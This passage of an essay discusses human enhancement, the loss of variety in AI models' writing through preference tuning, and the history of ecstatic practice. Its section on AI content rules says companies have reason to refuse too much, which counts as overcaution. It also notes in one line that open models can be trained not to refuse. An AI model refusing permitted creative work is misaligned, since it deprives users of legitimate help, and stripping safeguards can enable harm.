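In both redesigns, Anna still prefers the party to the Tuesday and the Tuesday to the funeral. If she chooses by average rating, she also makes the same choices between gambles, because multiplying every rating by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes which average is higher. So the claim that bliss would leave people unable to tell good from bad is logically wrong.

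Squeezing shrinks the party's lead over the Tuesday from 6 points to 0.9. If Anna can't notice a difference smaller than 1, she no longer has any reason to go out. Lifting avoids this problem, but it requires a brain that can reach 26 and still function. Bostrom thinks there may be a limit to how happy present humans can stay without becoming manic, though differently built minds might go further.

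A commenter on *Building Weirdtopia* suggests that the natural contrast to pleasure is sobriety, not pain. This seems right about ecstasy. James describes mystical states as brief, and a wild night feels wild partly because ordinary days are calmer. Engineers could preserve this contrast without any misery by keeping the gaps between ecstatic and sober states large enough, but a population at a permanent peak would lose it.

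The table also omits a loss that changing its numbers would not fix. At her friend's funeral, a redesigned Anna still feels very good, at 7.3 or 12. She can know that her friend is dead and that this is worse than an ordinary day, but it is doubtful that she is grieving. Bostrom would keep some of the feelings Pearce wants to abolish, since his posthuman can still be upset and angry where this is justified and constructive. Much art draws on the same feelings. In James Brown's first hit, "Please, Please, Please", a man begs a woman not to leave him, and listeners who had never minded losing anybody might enjoy the rhythm but miss what the song is about. Another commenter replies that memories of suffering, even false ones, might be enough. That would probably work, but it would mean giving people false memories of heartbreak to help them appreciate the music.

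The contrast objection succeeds against Pearce's aim of abolishing every unpleasant feeling, but not against his general plan. It also has to be weighed against the suffering he wants to remove, including severe depression, which doesn't make people appreciate parties more.

### Whose list it is

All three writers list what they would like more of, and each list reflects its writer's own tastes. In Bostrom's account of the early stages of becoming posthuman, the improved person gives up four hours of television a day and takes up the saxophone in a jazz band. They get more out of Proust than gossip magazines. Instead of spending weekends in the pub talking about football with their old friends, they find new friends with more significant things to discuss and start a local group to help political prisoners. Bostrom says the person's life has improved by any reasonable criteria, but the old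 friends, who have lost a friend, might have other criteria.

Bostrom could reply that this is one example among many. He allows for many kinds of excellent character, and his posthuman later plays a new game that mixes dance, humour and virtual reality. The improved person also chose each change and is glad of it. But people whose tastes have changed usually approve of their new tastes. The people Nguyen describes, whose values were captured by step counts, would also have said they were happy with their choices, so approval alone can't show that the change was an improvement.

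Yudkowsky's laws leave out humor, which he admits he "didn't happen to write about". If his essay "Value is Fragile" is right, a future that lacked one such thing might lose nearly everything of value. He doesn't intend the laws as a complete specification, but an engineer who treated them as one would build a world full of challenge, novelty and self-reliance but without humor.

Part of the problem is that any utopia is hard to describe. Cold Takes' *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* observes that such descriptions tend to sound dull, alien and homogeneous, and that they sound homogeneous because it is hard to portray people who live very differently from each other. So the sameness of written utopias is weak evidence that a real one would be uniform.

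Deviance is the hardest item to put on any list. Yudkowsky left a blank for sex, and one reader filled it with a world where total acceptance had taken all the fun out of sex, so people demanded a strict morality police. Everyone is expected to seek forbidden thrills and also to help punish anyone who does. This keeps the norm that deviance needs, but if everyone knows the police exist to make sex exciting, people who break the rules are only doing what they're supposed to do. To preserve real deviance, the designers would have to make some people sincerely disapprove, and those people would be right to feel used.

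Transhumanists usually answer that nobody should write the list. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) describes them as believing that individuals should have broad discretion over which enhancements they use, and that parents should normally have the right to choose for their children. If a million people choose separately, no single engineer's taste can prevail, which is a good answer as long as those people want different things.

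### What a million parents would choose

The BLTC talk gives a reason to think they wouldn't. Its speaker describes asking audiences how happy a temperament they would choose for a future child, on a scale of ten. Most said 8 or 9, and a surprising number said 10. The polls were informal, but they are probably not badly wrong. The talk predicts that as happier children become common, people will start to regard ordinary gloominess as an illness, so one generation's enhancement will become the next generation's treatment. Pearce asks what parent would want to give birth to "a low-status depressive 'loser'". Each couple in this story just wants a child who won't suffer, and none of them has a narrow idea of humanity or wants anyone else to conform.

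This would leave the world with fewer eccentrics only if the genes that parents reject also contribute to unusual minds. Two large Swedish studies and one Icelandic study offer some evidence on whether they do.

In *Creativity and Mental Disorder* (2011), Simon Kyaga and colleagues linked Swedish hospital records to census data on occupation. They compared about 300,000 people who had been in hospital for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression with their relatives and matched controls, to see how often each group held creative jobs, defined as artistic or scientific ones. The odds of holding such a job were about 35% higher for people with bipolar disorder than for controls. People with schizophrenia were over-represented only in artistic jobs, and people with depression weren't over-represented at all. Healthy siblings of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder also held creative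 jobs more often than controls did.

The siblings had no diagnosis, so illness itself can't explain their choice of work. A small amount of something that runs in these families may help people towards creative occupations, and a large amount may make them ill. It needn't be genetic, because siblings share a home as well as genes.

Kyaga and colleagues' second study, *Mental Illness, Suicide and Creativity* (2013), covered nearly 1.2 million patients and more diagnoses than the first, and found a weaker overall link. People in creative occupations were only 8% more likely than controls to have bipolar disorder, and no more likely to have the other conditions. This gives little support to the romantic idea that artists in general are mentally ill. Authors were an exception. They were slightly more than twice as likely as controls to have bipolar disorder and nearly 50% more likely to die by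 suicide.

Robert Power and colleagues looked at genes directly in *Polygenic Risk Scores for Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder Predict Creativity* (2015). A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants into one estimate of risk. They calculated scores for 86,292 Icelanders, of whom 1,024 belonged to national societies of actors, dancers, musicians, visual artists or writers. Members had higher scores for both disorders on average, and samples from Sweden and the Netherlands showed the same pattern. The effect was very small. A score one standard deviation higher went with roughly 17% higher odds of membership, and the scores explained about 0.25% of the variation in who became an artist.

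These studies suggest that the genes for psychosis and the genes for artistic work overlap slightly, but none of them measured eccentricity. In the Swedish data, a designer of shop displays counts as creative because of the job, while an accountant who spends his weekends on an eccentric art project doesn't.

### Choosing an embryo

Parents can already act on such scores. Clinics usually create several embryos during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and companies will now estimate each one's genetic risks before the parents decide which to use. The American company Orchid includes schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in its reports. Nucleus Genomics launched a service in June 2025 that lets parents compare up to 20 embryos on traits such as height and IQ as well as disease. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had advised in 2024 that clinics shouldn't yet offer polygenic screening,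 because nobody had shown that it helps patients.

These services differ from what the 2008 BLTC talk predicted. Its example was a single gene, the serotonin transporter, one version of which supposedly made people far more likely to become depressed after repeated misfortune. Much larger studies have since failed to find that effect. Companies now sell scores that combine many small genetic effects, so a parent who selects against one condition also shifts everything else the same variants influence.

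The Icelandic result allows a rough estimate of what this would do to the supply of artists:

- Siblings' scores vary less than those of unrelated people, with a standard deviation about 0.71 times as large.
- The lowest of five embryos is on average 1.16 sibling standard deviations below the family's average, which is 0.82 on the population scale.
- At 17% per standard deviation, a score that much lower reduces the odds of joining an artistic society by about 12%.
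- In Iceland, about 12 people in every thousand were members. After selection, the figure would be between 10 and 11.

The effect is negligible for one family, but if every couple selected embryos this way, the United States would lose about one artist in eight. Few couples can, since only about one American baby in forty comes from IVF. If all of those parents selected this way, the country would lose about 0.3% of its artists, too small a loss to notice.

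The same choice would also prevent a lot of illness. If a genetic score accounts for 7% of the variation in people's liability to schizophrenia, which is close to what current scores achieve in people of European ancestry, picking the embryo with the lowest score out of five would reduce the child's risk from about ten in a thousand to about five. If everybody did this, society would have roughly three fewer cases of schizophrenia for every artist it lost. It is hard to tell parents that they should accept the higher risk so that society has more artists.

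These figures may overstate the loss. They are calculated as if the scores predict artistic work as well among siblings as among strangers, which is often not true, and they leave out children who would have become artists if they hadn't become ill. But the figures could also understate the loss, because better scores would make selection stronger, and editing genes directly could change a child's score much more than choosing among five embryos. The averages also don't show the effect on rare people like Dalí. If extreme originality requires an unusually high score, a modest shift in the average would remove a larger share of the most original people than of ordinary painters. No study is large enough to test this.

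Pearce wants to spread an energetic happiness, full of ideas and appetite, that resembles mild mania much more than calm, and he complains that doctors medicate mildly manic people down to a duller normality. Bipolar disorder is also the condition with the clearest link to creative work. Yet embryo-screening companies offer to reduce the risk of it. Selecting against depression alone would fit Pearce's programme better and, judging by the Swedish data, reduce creativity less, although the genetic risks for depression and bipolar disorder partly overlap.

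### Enhancing to keep up

Many parents will want a successful child as well as a happy one. The British academic Alexander Thomas, in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), argues that people in an advanced capitalist economy would enhance themselves under pressure to compete, and that this would make them more alike. Enhancement would then be optional in the way an email address is, since people could refuse it but would find it hard to manage without.

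Thomas is describing one of Alexander's multipolar traps, but this one alters people's own minds. If ten people want one promotion, and a drug helps them concentrate but makes them less playful, all ten may end up taking it. Each would have the same chance of promotion as before, but nobody would joke in meetings, and they would be less playful at home too.

The trap requires that an enhancement matter mainly for people's rank and that everyone compete on the same scale. Many of the enhancements Bostrom wants don't meet the first condition. If everybody's hearing improved, everybody would enjoy music more, and nobody's gain would cancel anyone else's. The second condition holds less where there are many ways to succeed, since a comedian, for example, gains nothing from becoming more like an auditor. Yudkowsky thinks a good future should avoid making people compete with six billion others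 on a single flat playing field. He points out that our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where far more people could be the best at something.

Thomas's argument is therefore strongest for traits that employers and schools reward everywhere, such as concentration, stamina and an even temper. These traits also conflict most with staying up until three in the morning. Competition wouldn't stop anybody from buying a better sense of humour, but parents with a limited budget would probably buy concentration first.

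### The freedom to do wrong

Some philosophers want to change people's morals as well as their moods. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that this has become urgent because human morality evolved in small groups, where people cared about their neighbours and the near future, while technology now allows a few people to kill millions. They add that doing harm is much easier than doing good, since anyone who can drive could kill several people on the way to work, but few could save as many. In their view, making people cleverer without making them kinder would give more people the means to kill millions. So they recommend research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education. Pearce makes a similar suggestion when he asks whether a potentially hostile human is best disarmed by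 civics lessons or by a tablet of MDMA (ecstasy).

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the British philosopher John Harris objected to using drugs to make people more moral. He took from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that God made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argued that there is no virtue in doing what one can't help doing. He also doubted that a drug could remove bad impulses and leave the good ones. Anger makes people cruel, but it also makes them stand up to cruelty. Harris thought education and better reasoning were the way to improve people's conduct, because they leave the person to decide.

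Persson and Savulescu reply that a kinder disposition doesn't remove freedom. Some people are naturally kind and would never torture a cat, and nobody thinks they lack free will. If somebody became equally kind by taking a drug, they would be equally free. This seems right about dispositions, as long as people choose to take the drug. But Persson and Savulescu have at times thought the drug should be compulsory if it were safe, which strengthens Harris's case.

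Savulescu and Persson also tested their view on a more extreme example, the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When somebody is about to decide to do something gravely wrong, it changes their mind without their noticing. People remain free to do good, and the machine ignores small lies and minor cheating. Savulescu and Persson accept that it takes away the freedom to commit the worst acts, but they think the lives saved could justify that loss.

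Pranksters would do fairly well under such a machine, which would let Anna's colleague steal the spoons. The drugs would be more likely to stop him, because a prank takes some willingness to annoy people for one's own amusement. If he felt Anna's every slight discomfort as his own, he might leave her kitchen alone. He would also be less likely to play a cruel prank, but it is not obvious that any dose would prevent cruel pranks without also preventing mild ones.

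The machine is a greater threat to serious deviance, because somebody has to decide what it should treat as gravely wrong. In Britain in 1950, many respectable people would have included sex between men. Persson and Savulescu could reply that those people were mistaken about morality, and that their proposal assumes a correct morality. But people came to see the mistake partly because some men kept breaking the law and their neighbours could see that it did no harm. If a machine had changed those men's minds each time, their neighbours would have had much less reason to reconsider.

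## What shared AI systems do to variety of expression

Hundreds of millions of people already use a handful of AI models to draft emails, stories and wedding speeches. If the models give everybody similar answers, they could narrow what people express without changing anybody's brain. There is good evidence that the models' own writing lacks variety, fair evidence that people write more alike with a model's help, and little evidence about what people write and think afterwards.

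### How a model learns to be typical

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large and varied collection of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a contract, a sermon or a forum post in the appropriate style. But it is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference tuning, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to write more like the preferred ones.

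People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects how people rate answers, using 6,874 pairs from a public set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same request, and raters had judged them equally correct. The researchers used a base model to calculate how predictable each answer was and found that, on average, raters had scored the more predictable answer as more helpful. This may not be pure bias, since two correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing is often predictable, but a model trained on these ratings learns to be predictable either way.

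A slight preference for familiar text can have a large effect. Suppose several answers are equally good apart from their familiarity. Zhang and colleagues show that a fully tuned model gives each one a probability proportional to its base-model probability raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Here α is how much raters favour familiar text, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If the base model knows three equally funny jokes about coffee, the tuned model tells them this often:

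| Exponent γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raters don't favour familiar text) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

Nobody dislikes joke C, but with an exponent of 5 it comes up about once in 8,000 requests. Sirius blamed this kind of narrowing on engineers' limited idea of humanity. Here, the preference for the typical comes from ordinary raters, although engineers chose a procedure that exaggerates it.

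Models can lose variety through the examples they are trained on as well as through ratings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models with published intermediate training stages. A version built to reason step by step was fine-tuned on examples from only two other AI models, and it lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning before any preference tuning. A second version started from that narrowed model and regained some variety by learning from more varied sources, but then lost 23 percentage points in preference tuning. Both versions ended up with 34% to 38% of the base model's variety.

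Some of this loss was harmless, because wrong answers also add variety. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs. That explanation doesn't apply to stories, which have no correct answer. When a model wrote 16 stories from one prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6 after tuning. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The tuned models also used a wider vocabulary, which made their stories look more varied than they were.

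A small amount of training data can have a lasting effect on what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced a story that one model kept writing, about a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its later training data. But according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are more varied than the writing they are supposed to match, and fine-tuning can correct both too little variety and too much.

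### Time is a river

Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and had each model answer every request 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

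The models do repeat themselves, but less than these numbers suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study compared answers to the same request only with answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score fairly high even when their ideas differ. A metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief might score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas like these exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, though 15 newer models still used a river in 80.5% of those answers.

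Jiang and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human cliché. To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few metaphors from people online, but suspected that people had used language models to write most of them.

Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of several hundred answers. The raters often disagreed, and the programs developers use to predict human ratings were less accurate on the answers that divided them. Averaging the ratings can also hide unusual tastes. If three of the 25 people love a strange poem and the rest find it mediocre, its average score will be mediocre too, and training a model on that average will do little to make it write more poems like it.

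### When people write with a model

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024) gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was already less creative. But the stories were more alike than those people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the model but the range of stories narrows for everyone. It resembles Alexander's traps, except that someone who reads only one story is better off.

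In a slightly earlier experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Padmakumar and He attributed this mainly to the text the model contributed, and found that the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before.

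The newest experiment, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), shows that it matters where in the process a person takes part. In each chain of contributors, one planned a story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains had a different person at each step, and others used only copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Readers rated the AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human ones 4.35. But human stories from the same prompt differed more from each other, scoring 0.53 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.19 for the AI stories. Two AI chains both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

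The human stories were sometimes more varied because people ignored their instructions. One person was supposed to write about an AI becoming conscious but wrote about a young man asleep on a bench. The next person kept the scene and turned it into the AI's first experience of having a body, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. People in these chains often dropped or transformed what they received, whereas the AI mostly paraphrased it and added detail.

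Li and colleagues then put a person in one role of an otherwise automated chain. A human planner increased variety without lowering creativity, and the increase lasted through all the later AI stages. This fits the AI's tendency to keep what it is given, including an unusual plan. A human reviser also increased variety but made the stories less creative, while human writers and reviewers had less effect on variety. The researchers paid participants $3.25 for about 20 minutes of work, so the results may not apply to someone who has spent years on a novel.

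Experiments have had mixed results. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025), more than 800 people thought of creative uses for objects after seeing example ideas, some from other people and some from ChatGPT. Only some participants saw the ChatGPT ideas labelled as AI-written. Participants who saw many ChatGPT examples together produced more varied ideas, but their individual ideas weren't more creative. Variety may have increased because participants saw the AI ideas only as examples among others and still had to think of their own.

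Outside the laboratory, the effect seems clearer for style than for content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study in which Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing more uniform and less complex without changing its core content.

### After the model is gone

To find out whether models change people, researchers have to test them after they stop using the model, as Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) did in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. In two experiments with 1,100 participants, people used a model that gave answers, a model that acted as a coach, or no model, and then everyone worked alone. The models' help could improve performance while people had it, but those who had used a model sometimes did worse afterwards than those who had not.

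This is a warning about dependence, but it came from short tasks in a single session. A model's influence over ten years could be much larger if people forget how they used to write, or much smaller if they get bored with the model's most common phrases and avoid them. Nobody has followed people long enough to know, and long studies will be difficult because it is getting hard to find a comparison group that doesn't use AI.

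### Rules about sex and transgression

Preference tuning makes unusual text rarer as a side effect, but developers also exclude some kinds of writing deliberately. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to produce erotica, depictions of non-consensual sex or extreme gore unless a context such as science, news or art made this appropriate, and it banned sexual content involving minors outright. Anthropic's usage policy from September 2025 prohibited sexually explicit material, including erotic chat.

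The developers worry that some users are children, that people will make sexual images of others without their consent, and that vulnerable users will come to harm. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. He promised to allow erotica for verified adults in December, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults", but the company then postponed this.

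The case for these rules is much stronger for a fake nude picture of a real woman, which harms her, than for a sex scene between two invented adults in a novel, which doesn't obviously harm anyone. But a company can't easily tell a novelist from a fourteen-year-old, and a scandal hurts it far more than disappointing a novelist does. It therefore has a reason to refuse too much, even if everyone who works there has broad tastes.

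Developers set different limits on transgressive content. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its image generator a "spicy" setting. It tightened its rules in January 2026, after people used its Grok model to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. People can also run openly published models on their own computers and train them not to refuse. So the rules make transgressive writing less convenient without preventing it, which is how crowding out usually works. A novelist who drafts everything else with a chatbot may leave out the sex scene, or may write it alone and find it more original than the rest of the book.

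An adult mode would give people more freedom, but erotica that a company offers to verified adults is hardly deviant, just as a silly costume is hardly deviant on a day when the school allows it. Many people would happily accept this, because they want the erotica and don't care whether it breaks a norm.

### Getting variety back

The easiest remedy is to ask for variety. Zhang and colleagues had models write five answers at once and state the probability of each. When asked only for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," one model kept writing about a woman called Elara who vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. When asked for five stories with their probabilities, it wrote about a friend emailing that he was moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

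People who compared pairs of jokes rated their variety 1.83 out of 4 with the ordinary request and 3.01 with the request for several jokes and their probabilities. But asking for several jokes without probabilities already scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that stating probabilities works about as well as asking only for many answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried other wordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. These wordings increased the measured variety considerably but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

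Karouzos and colleagues conclude that using a finished model differently is not enough to restore the lost variety. That goes further than their evidence, because the main change they tested was turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning. With Zhang and colleagues' request, a different family of models kept about two thirds of the base model's variety in poems, compared with about a quarter with an ordinary request. A harder problem is that people have to want variety. If everyone asks for five jokes and picks the most familiar one, they will still tell the same joke.

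Giving models different histories may also make their writing more varied. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) let ten copies of Claude 2.1 chat with each other for 30 rounds, and the copies formed small groups with their own topics. The researchers then had them write sentences from sets of unrelated words. Pairs from distant groups wrote significantly more varied sentences than a single copy did, but pairs that had chosen each other did not. Human subcultures may produce variety in a similar way, by keeping people apart for a while and then letting them meet.

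Developers could also change the training. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) attribute the loss of variety to the penalty that keeps a tuned model close to the base model. In its usual form, this penalty gives majority opinions too much weight. They split it into two parts so that developers can adjust variety separately. Their models expressed a wider range of views and solved more hard problems when allowed many attempts. This gives companies a commercial reason to preserve at least the kind of variety that helps solve problems.

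*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other methods, including keeping good but rare answers as training examples and rewarding novelty and surprise. But a reward for surprise is still a proxy objective, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Variety alone also doesn't ensure good writing. One version of Olmo 3, trained without fine-tuning or preference tuning, kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

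### From sentences to ways of living

Almost all of this evidence is about text, while Sirius was worried about how people live. If everyone's jokes, love letters and song lyrics become more alike, part of life has become less varied. But most deviance isn't writing, so a man who has a chatbot write a typical cover letter can still spend the hour he saved rehearsing with his band, even if the band is bad.

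Narrow text would make lives more alike only if people asked models what to do, followed the advice, and got a narrower range of suggestions than they would have otherwise. People do ask models for this kind of help. Of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, about 15% involved brainstorming and nearly 24% involved developing a skill. None of these experiments measured how often people follow the advice. Suggestions from other sources may not be more varied, because friends, neighbours and magazines also recommend the same few things.

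The answer may even depend on whether researchers measure variety within one community or across many. In a hypothetical group of ten villages, each has its own dance, which everyone there does. A chatbot then recommends the same three of those dances to everybody, and each villager picks one. Variety rises within each village, from one dance to three, but falls across the ten villages, from ten dances to three. A villager who had always hated the local dance might still be glad of the change.

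## What became of ecstasy and deviance in technical societies

Villages lost dances long before chatbots existed. Measurement, efficiency and control have shaped work and government in rich countries for at least two centuries, so if engineering values crowd out ecstasy and deviance, some of the damage should already be visible.

Ecstasy could have become rare, because somebody banned it or because it lost out to other things (suppression). People could have kept pursuing it for their own reasons (survival), or in a way that suits an employer, a company or a state, which then has a reason to keep it going (absorption). Survival and absorption can happen together, as when a dancer loses herself completely in a club owned by a hedge fund.

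### Theories of exclusion

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of disenchantment in "Science as a Vocation", a 1917 lecture. He meant that modern people believe they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. A tram passenger usually doesn't know what makes the tram move, but he assumes that he could find out and that the explanation wouldn't involve spirits.

Weber said the most sublime values had withdrawn from public life into mysticism and close personal relationships, and elsewhere he described art and erotic love as refuges from rational routine. He didn't predict that ecstatic experience would vanish. If he was right, a technical society should have few public rites that everybody takes seriously, but many people could still experience ecstasy in private.

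The German philosopher Martin Heidegger made a more sweeping claim in "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), that modern technology is a way of seeing in which everything shows up as stock, ready for use. In his example, the Rhine becomes a supplier of water power, and it remains a river in a landscape only as something the holiday industry can order up for a tour group. Where this way of seeing rules, he wrote, "it drives out every other possibility of revealing".

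Even if people danced every night, Heidegger could still say they had lost what dancing used to reveal if they experienced it only as exercise or entertainment. His claim is very hard to test because no count of dancers could refute it. Weber's account at least implies something about where ecstasy should occur.

### Theories of absorption

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that ecstatic outbursts become more frequent and more extreme as "technique" restricts people more tightly. He used the term for all the methods people choose for their efficiency, in offices and schools as well as factories. He thought the outbursts relieve pressure and people then return to work, with nothing changed.

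The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse described a related idea, repressive desublimation, in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). Sigmund Freud had used "sublimation" to mean redirecting sexual energy into things like art. Marcuse thought such art kept alive a sense that life could be different, because it expressed desires that society refused to satisfy. He thought an affluent society satisfies more of these desires directly, but in a narrower form, and people lose their reason to object. He compared making love in a meadow, where the surroundings are part of the experience, with making love in a car, where only the sex is left.

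Suppose Anna hates her job and goes dancing every Friday. In Ellul's account, dancing makes the job bearable. In Marcuse's account, it may also stop her from wanting a different life. Either could be true of some people, but critics of technology who combine these accounts with the theories of exclusion can explain any outcome. They can say that technology drove dancing out if it declines, or absorbed it if it increases. Evidence of absorption should therefore show who benefits from the ecstasy and how they use or change it.

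### Trance in 488 societies

Institutionalised ecstasy is normal in human societies. *Altered States of Consciousness within a General Evolutionary Perspective* (Bourguignon and Evascu, 1977) reanalysed a survey of 488 societies worldwide. In 437 of them, about 90%, people had an established, culturally patterned form of trance. Some societies explained trance as the soul leaving the body, often with visions. Others explained it as a spirit taking over the body, and some had both kinds.

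The researchers took their non-random sample of 488 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a large database of societies that anthropologists have described. They compared the sample with the whole Atlas on 18 characteristics in each of six regions, and only 3 of the 108 comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than chance alone would usually produce. Neighbouring societies copy each other, which can make a custom look more universal than it is. But the researchers also drew a second sample of 84 societies without close linguistic ties, and 74 of those seem to have had trance too.

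Bourguignon and Evascu found that soul-absence trance was most typical of the simplest societies, while possession trance was most typical of larger ones with social classes, farming and layers of government. (In sub-Saharan Africa, three of the four measures showed the opposite pattern in the full sample.) So agriculture and bureaucracy seem to have changed how people entered trance without abolishing it.

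The survey doesn't support extending that conclusion to industrial societies, because the Atlas mostly describes peoples without industry. The researchers also left the 51 societies without trance out of their correlations, so the correlations can't show whether trance gets rarer as societies become more complex. An established form of trance also doesn't mean that most people took part, since a society counted as having one whether everybody danced into trance each month or one shaman did it for them.

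### How Europe lost its carnivals

The best-known account of what became of ecstasy as societies industrialized is *Dancing in the Streets* (2007) by the American writer Barbara Ehrenreich. Medieval people danced in churches until the clergy pushed them out, and then they danced in the streets. She reports that about one day in four was an official holiday in fifteenth-century France. From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, authorities across Europe repeatedly passed laws against carnivals, fairs and public dancing. Missionaries and colonial officials then did the same on other continents.

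Protestant reformers opposed the festivities as sinful, and employers wanted people at work on Monday. Rulers feared crowds, sometimes with good reason. The historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie described how artisans in the French town of Romans used the carnival of 1580 to protest against taxes and mock the town's notables, who responded by killing the artisans' leaders. That counts against Ellul's view of ecstasy as a harmless release, since the notables clearly saw the carnival as a threat.

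Only the employers' motive is close to engineering values. Employers needed factory workers to arrive sober and on time most days of the year, which was impossible with a calendar full of carnivals. But much of the suppression came before the factories, and the clergy who led it weren't trying to make people more efficient. Ehrenreich's history therefore shows that a society can lose most of its communal ecstasy, but that engineering values caused only a small part of the loss she describes.

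It also relies heavily on laws and complaints, which are ambiguous evidence. If a town banned dancing every ten years, people there were probably still dancing. In Trinidad, the British restricted carnival drumming in the 1880s, so players beat tuned lengths of bamboo instead. By the 1940s they were turning industrial waste into instruments, using discarded oil drums, and the steel band became the sound of the carnival.

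Ecstatic religion also grew in the twentieth century. Pentecostalism, in which worshippers may speak in tongues or fall to the floor, began growing rapidly in Los Angeles in 1906 and has since spread through many of the world's largest cities. Estimates now put the number of Pentecostal and similar Christians at about 600 million. Many of them never speak in tongues, so the figure overstates how common trance is, but a movement this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology drives out ecstasy.

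### What Americans tell pollsters

Private experience has persisted too, at least in the United States. *Mystical Experiences* (Heimlich, 2009) reports that 49% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they had had a religious or mystical experience, described in the question as a "moment of sudden religious insight or awakening". In 1962 the figure was 22%. Even among people with no religious affiliation, 30% reported such an experience in 2009.

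The increase is probably smaller than it looks. Gallup, which ran the 1962 poll, gives the figure as 20%, and the difference comes from whether people with no recorded answer are counted. More importantly, the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports 31.8% for the same question in a 1966 Gallup survey. It is unlikely that a tenth of the country had its first mystical experience in four years, so the 1962 figure may be unusually low. From 1966 until the mid-1990s the figure stayed at about a third, then rose to nearly half by 2006. The 2009 question also came near the end of a long interview about religion, which could have reminded people of experiences they would otherwise not have mentioned.

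Newer surveys use different questions. In Pew Research Center's *Spiritual experiences* (2023), 45% of Americans said they had had a sudden feeling of connection with something from beyond this world. In the Center's latest Religious Landscape Study, in a chapter also called *Spiritual experiences*, 93% said they feel awe at the beauty of nature at least several times a year, and 61% at least weekly. Such awe is very different from dancing oneself into a trance, but one would not expect to find it in a population that sees rivers only as water power.

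None of these surveys measures how intense the experiences were. People may also have become more willing to talk about them, or to call an ordinary good mood spiritual. But only a very large error in the figures could hide a collapse in such experiences. The figures fit Weber's expectation that mystical experience would persist in private, and they count against the stronger theory that people in technical societies stop having it.

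### The decline of deviance

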